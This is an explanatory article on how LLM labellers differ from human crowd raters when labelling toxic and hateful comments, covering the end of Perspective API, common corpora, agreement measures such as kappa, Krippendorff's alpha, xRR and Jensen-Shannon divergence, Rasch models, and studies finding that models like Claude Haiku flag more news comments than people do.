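# How large language models differ from human annotators when labelling toxic online speech, and what the disagreements show

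## What is being compared when an LLM and people label the same comments?

Toxicity labelling means sorting online comments by whether they are rude, hateful or otherwise abusive. Platforms do it to decide what to hide or remove, and researchers do it to measure how much abuse a forum holds, for example, or whether arguments get nastier as they go on. The labels used to come from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk), coders trained by research teams, or classifiers (programs that learn from comments people have already labelled). A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, needs no labelled examples to start. A researcher describes what counts as toxic, pastes in a comment and asks for a label. An LLM used this way is an LLM labeller.

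In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) still cite it in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, but qualify its claim with "sometimes". To say that a model labels better than a person, researchers need a third label to compare both against. For toxic speech, that label also comes from people, a problem that newer models have not removed.

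### The end of Perspective

For most of the past decade, toxicity research relied on Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Fifty use it to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 61 use it to grade the output of language models.

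Jigsaw will end its Perspective API service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and offers no help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people want a standalone tool. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) expect LLMs to make the next round of measurements.

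Perspective was a flawed instrument. Jigsaw retrained its model without version numbers, so scores could change without researchers being able to tell which version had produced them. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, and around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic while 232 went the other way. Most studies also converted the score to a yes or no at a threshold they chose themselves and often didn't report. Replacing Perspective with an LLM doesn't solve the threshold problem, and it means that earlier and later studies measure toxicity with different tools. If the LLM's labels differ systematically from human judgement, the findings will reflect that difference.

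### One comment, two routes

Yue and Vance use the example of a comment posted under a news article: "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." It comes from Civil Comments, an archive of posts from news sites.

Several crowd raters judged each comment without seeing the comment it replied to. They could label it very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. Their guidelines described a very toxic comment as very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to make the reader leave the discussion. A toxic comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the reader leave. Two thirds of the comments that Yue and Vance study have exactly four raters, and a few have many more.

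The released data give, for each comment, the share of raters who picked either of the toxic options. Yue and Vance turn that share into a label by calling a comment toxic when at least half of its raters did. A two–two tie among four raters therefore counts as toxic, and a "hard to say" counts as a vote against. The result is the gold label, the human reference for that comment. "Gold" is the field's usual word, but it overstates a label that only records how a few people voted under one rule. No rater called the lead-paint comment toxic, so its gold label is non-toxic under any rule.

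Yue and Vance sent the same comment to Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models. The request opens with a standing instruction that tells the model to act as a careful moderator of comments on news articles. It then lists the raters' four options, lettered A to D, with the same definitions the raters had, followed by the comment in quotation marks and an instruction to answer with a single letter. Yue and Vance limited the reply to five tokens (words or pieces of words). A script then searches for the first standalone capital A, B, C or D and counts A or B, the two toxic options, as a flag.

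Haiku flagged the lead-paint comment, while the human raters, given the same text and question, labelled it acceptable. A model over-flags when it flags a comment labelled acceptable in the human reference, and under-flags when it fails to flag one labelled toxic there. The comparison alone cannot show whether the raters or the model judged the lead-paint comment better.

A cut is the point on a labeller's scale above which a comment counts as flagged. The lettered answers have one built in, between "toxic" and "hard to say", but with other reply formats the researcher has to choose it. Yue and Vance also asked Haiku for a rating from 0 to 100, where any number could be the cut. From Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose internals are open, they read off the probability of the two toxic answers. With the same prompt, Qwen flagged 57.0% of comments when the cut was a probability of one half, and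 7.5% when they raised the cut until Qwen flagged about as many comments as the crowd calls toxic. So whether an LLM labels a comment toxic depends partly on where the cut is.

Other studies prompt the model differently. Casanova and colleagues asked their models for a prediction and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and in their barest condition gave only the name of the task, with no definition. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine LLMs the same ten-question survey as human raters, word for word, and asked for the answers in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read. A model given the raters' own wording is much more directly comparable to them than a model given only the word "toxic".

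Some model replies contain no usable answer, which leaves those comments without a model label. The human votes in a released corpus are fixed, but a model can label the same comment differently when it is run again. When Yue and Vance relabelled a sample of about 60,000 comments in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's flags changed.

### Toxic, offensive, hateful

"Toxicity" has no single meaning. Under Jigsaw's public definition, which much of the field adopted, a toxic comment is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to Perspective's raters accepted either condition alone, so the raters who produced the training labels used a looser standard than the published one. They also doubt the premise that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's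 feeds reduced the time they spent there. This suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged while driving others away.

Hate speech is usually defined more narrowly than toxic speech. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) define it as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult the group's members. They put other offensive language in a separate category, which can include quoted rap lyrics and slurs that teenagers use in video games. They told their raters that no single word, however offensive, is enough to make a post hate speech.

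*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova and colleagues' plain-language account of their own study, includes a comment that illustrates the difference between toxicity and hate speech: "you are awful at this". In an online game, the comment can count as toxic because it insults another player. It is not hate speech, because it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group (one defined by race, religion, sexuality and the like). A labeller that flags it agrees with a gold label for gaming toxicity but is over-flagging when compared with a gold label for hate speech.

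Hate speech, the narrower category, does not fit entirely within toxic speech either. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) classes "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as implicit hate speech, meaning hate in coded or indirect language. The sentence contains no insult or swear word, so a rater who takes "toxic" to mean "rude" could easily not label it toxic.

Researchers often blur these categories. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that use Perspective's toxicity score to answer questions about hate speech or political incivility, without mentioning the mismatch. Researchers can make the same mistake with an LLM if they prompt it about toxicity and compare its answers with hate speech labels. Part of the resulting disagreement would then come from the difference in definitions rather than from errors by the model or the raters.

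### The corpora

Most comparisons of human and LLM labels use the same few public datasets, which differ in where the texts came from and what the raters had to decide.

- Civil Comments holds posts from independent English-language news sites, written between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released about 1.8 million of them with answers to the four-option toxicity question, and 8% count as toxic. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, put the number of raters at up to ten per comment, with more for selected ones.
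- Measuring Hate Speech has 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 raters, who answered the ten survey questions that Sachdeva and Boudol later put to LLMs. The questions run from sentiment and respect through insult and dehumanisation to violence and genocide. A set of 70 reference comments has more than 200 ratings each.
- Davidson and colleagues collected 24,802 tweets that contain terms from a list of hate words. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the majority decided. Only 5% came out as hate speech and 76% as merely offensive.
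- Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, took 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, and gave each to three crowd workers. The workers chose hate, offensive or normal, named the group under attack and highlighted the words that justified the choice. On 919 posts all three chose differently, and the researchers set those aside.
- For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues gathered tweets from the accounts of US hate groups and filtered out those with explicit slurs or swear words. Three crowd workers per tweet chose between explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. They were unanimous on 45.6% of the tweets.
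- *Social Bias Frames* (2019) is a compilation of 44,671 posts from mixed sources, with notes on which group a post targets and what it implies about that group. By ElSherief and colleagues' count, 44.8% fall in the hate class, and 31% of the posts are the set-up question of a mean joke.

None of these is a random sample of what people write online. Searching for slurs or hate groups yields a collection with far more abuse than an ordinary comment section, or a different kind of abuse.

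The labels contain mistakes too. Davidson and colleagues found that their raters had labelled a tweet as hate speech when it asked why nobody boycotts the "racist" Redskins, a former name of Washington's American football team. They suspect the raters skimmed it. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 posts on which a classifier had disagreed with HateXplain's labels and judged 335 of the cases problematic. They reviewed only disagreements, so their count is a poor guide to HateXplain as a whole. But it does suggest that a model's disagreement with the gold label is weak evidence that the model is wrong if nobody has checked the comment.

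### Counting the errors

When every comment has a gold label and a flag, five simple quantities describe how a labeller behaves. The table gives them for Haiku on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts, and for a single human rater as a benchmark. For this benchmark, Yue and Vance picked one of each comment's raters at random and compared that person's label with the majority label of the others. The single rater's base rate and precision, and Haiku's precision, are calculated from the figures they report.

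| Quantity | What it is | Haiku | One rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of comments that are toxic under the gold labels | 7.6% | about 6.6% |
| Flag rate | Share of comments that the labeller calls toxic | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| True-positive rate | Share of gold-toxic comments that the labeller flags | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| False-positive rate | Share of gold-non-toxic comments that the labeller flags | 18.8% | 6.5% |
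| Precision | Share of flagged comments that are toxic under the gold labels | about 22% | about 39% |

The base rates differ slightly because the single rater faces a slightly different reference, one that leaves out that person's own vote.

The quantities hang together. Out of 1,000 comments, 76 are gold-toxic, and Haiku flags about 49 of them. It also flags about 174 of the other 924. That makes 223 flags, of which 49 are right by the gold standard, hence a precision of 22%. In general,

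precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ flag rate.

In the human column, when one rater calls a comment toxic, the majority of the other raters disagrees about six times in ten. This is partly ordinary human disagreement and partly a result of how rare toxic comments are in this corpus. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds about nine wrong flags per 1,000 comments, while raising the true-positive rate by one point adds less than one correct flag.

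For the same reason, precision measured on one corpus does not carry over to another. Haiku's two error rates would change on a different corpus, but even if they stayed as they are in the table, its precision would be about 15% on a collection where 5% of the texts are positive, like the hate speech class in Davidson and colleagues' tweets. With the 44.8% of *Social Bias Frames*, it would be about 74%. Agreement scores such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, also change with the base rate.

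## How is the gap between human and LLM labels measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comments on which the LLM's label matches the gold label. It means little when toxic comments are rare. If 80 of 1,000 comments have a gold label of toxic, roughly the proportion in Civil Comments, a program that never flags anything still matches the gold label on the other 920, or 92%.

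### Cohen's kappa on 1,000 comments

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck if each kept the same flag rate but handed out the flags at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose labeller A flags 52 of the 80 toxic comments and 173 of the other 920. These error rates are close to Haiku's on news comments. A matches the gold label on 52 toxic and 747 non-toxic comments, so observed agreement is 0.799. A's flag rate is 0.225. If A flagged comments at random at that rate, A and the gold labels would both be toxic on 0.225 × 0.08 = 0.018 of the comments and both non-toxic on 0.775 × 0.92 = 0.713, so chance agreement is 0.731. Kappa is (0.799 − 0.731) ÷ (1 − 0.731), or about 0.25.

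Labeller B is far more reluctant and flags 14 of the 80 and 5 of the others. Its observed agreement is 0.929, its chance agreement is 0.904, and its kappa is about 0.26. (The program that never flags gets a kappa of exactly 0.)

| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-toxic comments flagged | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) |
| Other comments flagged | 173 of 920 (18.8%) | 5 of 920 (0.5%) |
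| Flag rate | 22.5% | 1.9% |
| Precision | 23% | 74% |
| Raw agreement | 79.9% | 92.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Kappa if half the comments were toxic | 0.46 | 0.17 |

A and B make very different errors, which their kappas alone don't show. A platform that hid every comment A flags would hide 173 acceptable comments to catch 52 toxic ones. If it used B instead, it would leave up 66 of the 80 toxic comments. A researcher who used A to measure how much toxicity a forum holds would report nearly three times the gold figure, and with B about a quarter of it. A study therefore needs to report the flag rate and both error rates alongside kappa.

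Real models err in both directions. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models whether posts from the HateXplain dataset were hate speech. Llama 3.1 missed 2,794 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 691 others, while Mistral Nemo missed 620 and wrongly flagged 7,175.

A and B tie only because of the base rate. If half of the comments were toxic and each labeller kept its two error rates, A's kappa would rise to 0.46 and B's would fall to 0.17. So a kappa from a corpus that researchers built by searching for slurs can't be compared with one from an ordinary comment section.

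### How well does one person do?

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". A kappa of 0.6 is a common minimum for publication. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, object that such fixed thresholds make no sense for subjective crowd work. They note that agreement among people judging the toxicity of online discussions runs between 0.2 and 0.4, which is below that minimum.

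A more useful comparison is the single-rater benchmark, which measures how well one randomly drawn rater agrees with the majority of the others. In Yue and Vance's results on Civil Comments, a single rater has a median kappa of 0.43 over 20 draws, while the LLM settings score between 0.10 and 0.33. Labeller A's 0.25 is therefore a poor score, because a randomly chosen crowd worker does clearly better.

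Piot and colleagues ran a similar test on corpora with three raters per post, comparing each rater with the consensus of the other two. The human kappas were between 0.46 and 0.49 on HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, which are in English, and between 0.82 and 0.85 on DETESTS, which is in Spanish. An LLM with a kappa of 0.47 would match a human rater on the English posts but fall far short of one on the Spanish posts.

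A serious weakness of the benchmark is that the "single rater" is really thousands of people, whose quirks partly cancel out across a corpus, while an LLM's quirks are the same for every comment. An LLM could therefore equal the single rater's kappa and still distort a study's results more. Yue and Vance prove that even a kappa of 0.9 does not guarantee that a finding is correct.

Yue and Vance also test whether a low kappa arises because an LLM sets a lower threshold for toxicity than people do or because it disagrees with them about which comments are worst. One method is to raise the threshold, as they did with Qwen, until the LLM flags as many comments as have a toxic gold label. With the threshold for its 0–100 ratings set this way, Haiku's kappa was 0.31, against 0.24 for its lettered answers on the same sample. The rating prompt also changed the definition of toxicity, so the threshold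 may not explain the whole difference. The other method is to move the human threshold. To see how the crowd would label the corpus if it flagged as many comments as the LLM, they rank comments by the share of raters who voted toxic and flag that many from the top.

Matching the flag rates is a good way to compare rankings, but it removes over-flagging. If an LLM must flag exactly as many comments as the gold labels mark as toxic, the number of wrong flags always equals the number of misses. A study that reports only matched results would leave out how the model behaves when it answers the question it was asked.

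### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa compares two labellers. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, copes with raters who skipped some comments, and can treat "agree" versus "strongly agree" as a smaller disagreement than "agree" versus "strongly disagree". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give it in plain form:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement observed within texts ÷ disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels)

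As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Kappa estimates chance agreement from each labeller's own flag rate, while alpha pools everyone's labels as if the labellers were interchangeable. A difference in flag rates therefore lowers alpha more than kappa. Between the gold labels and labeller A, alpha is 0.22 and kappa is 0.25. Between the gold labels and labeller B, alpha is 0.25.

The gap between average kappa and alpha can be much wider. Among the three LLMs that Piot and colleagues ran on HateXplain, the average kappa between pairs was 0.24 but alpha was −0.03, probably because Nemo flagged far more posts than the other two models. Among the three human raters, both figures were 0.51. A reader who saw only the average kappa would think the three models agreed somewhat, while one who saw only alpha would think they agreed no more than expected by chance.

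A high alpha among LLMs also doesn't mean that they agree with people. On the last question in Sachdeva and Boudol's survey, whether a comment is hate speech, their nine LLMs had an alpha of 0.86, against 0.66 for the human raters. But the LLMs matched the median human answer less well on this question than on any other, with an average kappa of 0.70 (weighted to penalise large gaps more than small ones). Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that raters can agree reliably on a biased assessment.

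### Cross-rater reliability (xRR)

To compare LLMs with people as groups, researchers need to know how much the two groups disagree with each other relative to how much the members of each group disagree among themselves. Wong and colleagues designed xRR, or cross-replication reliability, to measure this. They chose the name because they had in mind two runs of the same rating task with different raters. Piot and colleagues call it cross-rater reliability.

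The first of the calculation's two steps gives cross-kappa. This step pairs every rater in one group with every rater in the other on the same comment and measures how often they disagree. It then repeats this with ratings of randomly paired comments to find how much disagreement to expect by chance. Cross-kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With one rater in each group, it equals Cohen's kappa.

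The second step divides cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal agreement:

normalised xRR = cross-kappa ÷ √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

Wong and colleagues tried this on videos of faces that raters in three cities labelled for emotion. For "awe", cross-kappa between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but raters within each city barely agreed either (0.12 in both), and the normalised score was 0.69. So raters in the two cities saw awe in roughly similar videos, although their labels were noisy. For "contentment", raters agreed fairly well within Mexico City (0.45) and within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but cross-kappa between the two cities was −0.03. Raters in each city shared a stable idea of what contentment looks like, but that idea differed between the cities. Measuring only the agreement within each city would have missed this difference,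 and the same could happen with a group of LLMs and a group of people.

The division can mislead when one of the groups consists of LLMs. On HateXplain, Piot and colleagues' human raters agreed with each other at 0.51 and their LLMs at 0.24, so normalising divides the cross-kappa by about 0.35, which nearly triples it. Their normalised result of 0.41 therefore corresponds to a cross-kappa of only about 0.15. The correction would be fair if the LLMs disagreed because of random errors, but their disagreement was systematic, since Nemo over-flagged while the other two under-flagged. The formula still treats this disagreement as noise, which makes the LLMs look closer to people.

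### Comparing probabilities with votes

These comparisons usually start from yes-or-no labels. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, it gets the same gold label as a comment that all ten call toxic. Researchers can preserve this difference by comparing the share of raters who call a comment toxic with the LLM's probability that it is toxic. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), which tests LLMs on hate and abuse datasets, does this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and puts less weight on precision and similar scores, because those scores count only the most probable answer.

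The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with their average. Let p be the human votes, q the LLM's probabilities and m the average of the two:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p × log(p ÷ m)

The sum runs over the possible labels. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, so the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

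For the comment that six of ten raters call toxic, p is 0.6 for toxic and 0.4 for non-toxic. If one LLM puts the probability of toxic at 0.95, the average m is 0.775 and 0.225, the two KL terms are 0.110 and 0.171, and the JSD is 0.14. If another LLM puts the probability at 0.45, its JSD is 0.016. With the cut at one half, only the first LLM gets the gold label right, even though the second is much closer to the raters' 60/40 split.

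Cross-entropy gives the same ranking here. It averages the negative log (base 2) of the probability the LLM gave to each human vote, and comes to 1.77 bits for the first LLM and 1.04 for the second. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) explains that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between votes and probabilities plus a constant, the entropy of the votes. That entropy is 0.97 bits for a six–four split, so cross-entropy can't reach 0 on a comment that splits the raters. It also has no upper limit. An LLM that gave one label a probability of 100% would score infinity if even one rater chose another. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses JSD for hate speech partly because it is bounded.

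Subtracting the human share from the LLM's probability shows the direction of the error, which neither distance does. The difference is +0.35 for the first LLM and −0.15 for the second. Its average over a corpus shows whether the LLM tends to rate comments as more toxic than people do.

A distance also needs a human baseline, for the same reason that kappa does. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a JSD of 0.39 between a group of LLMs and human coders, only slightly more than the 0.35 between two halves of the human coders. Part of such a distance comes from having few raters. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a panel of four will still unanimously call it toxic about 13% of the time.

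Some researchers mainly want to know whether an LLM can identify the comments that people disagree about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures this by correlating the variance of the human votes with the variance implied by the LLM's probabilities. The variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who call a comment toxic, or the probability the LLM gives to that label, and it is largest when the votes split evenly. Variance alone is not enough, as the paper's examples show, because a human share of 0.2 and an LLM probability of 0.8 give the same variance but point to opposite labels. The paper therefore also reports the average gap between share and probability, which can mislead too. If the human shares on two comments are 0.33 and 0.40, an LLM that answers 0.40 and 0.33 has a smaller average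 gap than one that answers 0.15 and 0.40, but it puts the two comments in the wrong order.

The results also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. Ni and colleagues compared two methods in 120 settings on five datasets, one of them a hate speech corpus from Gab. In the first, they asked the LLM what proportion of annotators would choose the label. In the second, they asked ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. Asking for the proportion came closer to the human shares in 92.5% of the comparisons, but it was better at predicting the majority label in only 28.3%. Researchers might therefore need different prompts for the same model, depending on whether they want to measure disagreement accurately or get the best yes-or-no label.

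Another method keeps the usual error counts but weights them by the annotators' votes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant hate speech on TikTok, turns k positive votes out of N into a share of (k + 1) ÷ (N + 2), so that a unanimous vote from a small panel is not treated as certain. If three of four raters call a comment hateful, an LLM's flag on it counts as 0.67 of a correct flag and 0.33 of a wrong one. Disagreeing with a clear majority therefore lowers an LLM's score more than disagreeing with a narrow one, and the method still counts wrong flags separately from misses.

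### The many-facet Rasch model

Vote shares count all raters equally, although some people call almost anything hateful and others hardly anything. A comment's share goes up if it happens to be assigned to three easily offended raters. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how readily each rater flags comments separately from how hateful each comment is. Kennedy and colleagues used it to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and Sachdeva and Boudol use it to place LLMs on the same scale as people.

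The model applies to surveys in which the answers run from less to more hateful, such as "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". It predicts the odds that a rater picks one answer over the answer just below it:

log odds = comment score − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold

- The comment score is how hateful the comment is, whoever rates it and whichever question they answer.
- Item difficulty is how much it takes for raters in general to give a hateful answer to a question. "Does this call for killing a large group of people?" has a higher difficulty than "Is this insulting?"
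- Rater severity is how much it takes for this particular rater to give a hateful answer to any question.
- The threshold is the extra step from one answer to the next. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take more than moving from "disagree" to "agree".

In the model, a severe rater is one who rarely calls anything hateful, so an LLM that over-flags has low severity. This is the reverse of everyday usage, where a severe moderator is one who removes a lot. The term fits exam marking, a standard use of these models, because a severe examiner gives low marks. Here, the marks are for hatefulness.

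All four terms are measured in logits. A change of one logit multiplies or divides the odds by e, about 2.7. Suppose a comment has a score of 1, a yes-or-no question has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold is 0. A rater with severity 0 then has log odds of 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of answering yes. A rater with severity −1 has odds of 7.4 to 1, an 88% chance. On a question with a difficulty of 4, the same two raters would answer yes 5% and 12% of the time. The same difference in severity can therefore change many labels or few, depending on how close the comment is to the point where yes and no are equally likely.

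Under this model, raters who differ in severity should disagree. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters need not agree as long as each is consistent, but the same pattern would count as low reliability under kappa or alpha.

The model can separate a severe rater from one who happened to get mild comments only if raters label some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. A corpus with one yes-or-no question and no record of who answered it can't support this analysis, and much of the research on LLM labels has only such data.

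### How Sachdeva and Boudol placed LLMs on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol gave the survey to four proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five open ones (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5). Each model first named the group a comment was about, then answered ten questions on sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status (whether the comment presents the group as inferior), dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends the group, and whether it is hate speech. The hate speech question offered yes, no or unclear, and the other nine offered five answers each.

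The researchers first fitted the Rasch model to the human ratings. Where people had not used a question's five answers as an ordered scale, the researchers merged some of the answers, leaving the genocide question, for instance, with two. This gave every comment a score and every question a difficulty based only on human judgement.

Then they fixed those scores and difficulties and fitted the model to the LLMs' answers on the 70 reference comments, estimating only each LLM's severity and the thresholds. An LLM's severity therefore measures how readily it gives hateful answers about comments that human ratings have already placed on the scale. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human rater. Llama 3.3 70B was 1.09 logits more severe than GPT-5.4, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times as high.

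For finer comparisons, the researchers added one term to the model that lets an LLM's severity vary by question and another that lets it vary by the group a comment targets. The comparison of target groups used a larger set of 5,990 comments, each with at least four human raters, at least three quarters of whom agreed on the target. The researchers also reversed the order of the questions and re-estimated the severities.

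In a separate analysis, they built a scale from the LLMs' answers to the larger set, without anchoring it to the human scale. The two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the thresholds for the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions were out of order, so the models were not using the five answers as steps from less to more. The LLMs' alpha on the violence question was 0.76, so a researcher who checked only agreement would have missed this problem.

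Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one answer per comment from each LLM. An LLM's severity is also an average over the comments it labelled. If an LLM over-flagged only comments with a particular feature, the statistical model would show this only as a slightly lower overall severity, unless the researcher already suspected that feature and added a term for it.

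## Do LLMs flag more than people do, and what sets them off?

LLMs flag far more ordinary news comments as toxic than people do. Crowd annotators label 7.6% of the comments in Yue and Vance's corpus toxic by majority vote, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flags 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model from the same company, flags 27.1% of a smaller sample.

Yue and Vance reconstructed reply threads from the Civil Comments training file, which records who replied to whom. They kept threads of at least two comments in which Haiku and Qwen had labelled every comment, leaving 1,251,487 comments in 270,967 threads under 57,769 articles. Nobody chose these comments by searching for slurs, so the flag rates should be close to those in a real comment section. The labels from Sonnet and four more open models, and the 0–100 ratings, cover only a 5% sample of the articles, with 60,668 comments. Yue and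 Vance also ran seven ready-made classifiers and repeated the comparison on Reddit, Gab, Wikipedia talk pages and a set of chatbot dialogues.

### How much of the excess comes from the cut?

The table shows how three of the models label news comments at two cutoffs. For the "matched" rows, Yue and Vance raised the cutoff until the model flagged about as many comments as the crowd calls toxic.

| Labeller and cut | Flag rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
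| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% |
| Haiku, lettered answers | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% |
| Sonnet, lettered answers | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen, probability above one half | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% |
| Haiku, 0–100 rating, matched | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% |
| Sonnet, 0–100 rating, matched | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen, probability, matched | 7.5% | 27.5% | 5.8% |

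A single human rater also flags more comments than the majority vote does (10.0% against 7.6%), because an objection from only one rater is outvoted. The single-rater rate is therefore a fairer comparison for a model. Haiku flags a little over twice as many comments as a single rater, and Sonnet almost three times as many. Haiku catches only a slightly larger share of the toxic comments than a single rater does, and it wrongly flags nearly three times as large a share of the others.

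The matched cut removes the excess flags by design, and all three models then wrongly flag a smaller share of acceptable comments than a person does. But they also miss more than 60% of the toxic comments, while a person misses about 40%. Moving the cut doesn't make any of the models as good a labeller as one crowd worker.

Sometimes no available cut is suitable. If only "very toxic" counts as a flag, Haiku's lettered answers flag 0.9% of comments and find 6.1% of the toxic ones. If "toxic" counts too, they flag 22.3% of comments. Ordinary validation wouldn't prevent a researcher from choosing this looser cut. Yue and Vance simulated a study that picks the cut with the best kappa on 500 gold labels, and it picked the looser one in 97% of the simulations.

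Classifiers have the same problem with default thresholds. IMSYPP, a hate speech classifier, flags 37.3% of the news comments at its usual setting. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier that Yue and Vance use as a stand-in for Perspective, flags 3.8% at a threshold of 0.6.

The question matters as much as the cutoff, and a narrower one can make the over-flagging disappear. Two of the other corpora hold Reddit and Gab conversations that researchers found by searching for hate keywords. When asked whether each post was hate speech, Haiku flagged 14.8% of the Reddit posts and 41.0% of the Gab posts, while the human annotators marked 23.6% and 43.3%. When asked the toxicity question about the same posts, Haiku flagged 47.6% and 63.6%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the annotators read whole conversations and Haiku saw single posts. LLMs therefore don't always over-flag, but they do when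 labelling toxicity in ordinary comment sections, and on hate speech corpora when they answer a wider question than the raters did.

### Do more capable models flag less?

LLMs flag somewhat more than people do. All nine LLMs that Sachdeva and Boudol placed on the human scale flag more readily than the median human rater. They also gave the 70 reference comments to a larger set of 33 models and compared each model's severity (its reluctance to flag) with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. The correlation was 0.52, so more capable models tend to flag less.

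A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation (0.52² = 0.27), and models from the same company often differed widely. Sachdeva and Boudol offer three possible reasons for the correlation, but can't tell from their data which of these explain it: changes in how companies train models after the initial stage, the spread of models that reason before they answer, and better judgement of nuance.

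Older models showed a similar trend. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven LLMs, from Gemma 2B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on comments from Civil Comments that raters had found acceptable. Larger models generally flagged fewer of these comments than smaller ones from the same group, and commercial models flagged fewer than open ones. But Sonnet 5.5 flags more news comments than Haiku 5.5, so choosing the stronger of two models doesn't guarantee fewer false positives.

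Readiness to flag also depends on the question. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, all nine LLMs were even readier to answer "yes" to "is this hate speech?" than their overall severity would predict. They were mostly more reluctant than predicted on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. After reading the largest disagreements between LLMs and people, the researchers concluded that LLMs take the severe questions more literally than people do and apply the general hate speech label more broadly. This is a problem for research because many studies ask only the general question.

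Most of the nine models flagged less readily when the survey's questions came in reverse order, with genocide first and sentiment last. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half.

### What happens when hate is rare?

Even a low false-positive rate can greatly reduce precision when the target is rare, and hate speech on a whole platform is far rarer than toxicity in a comment section. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, all posted during 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's hate speech policy at the time. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful.

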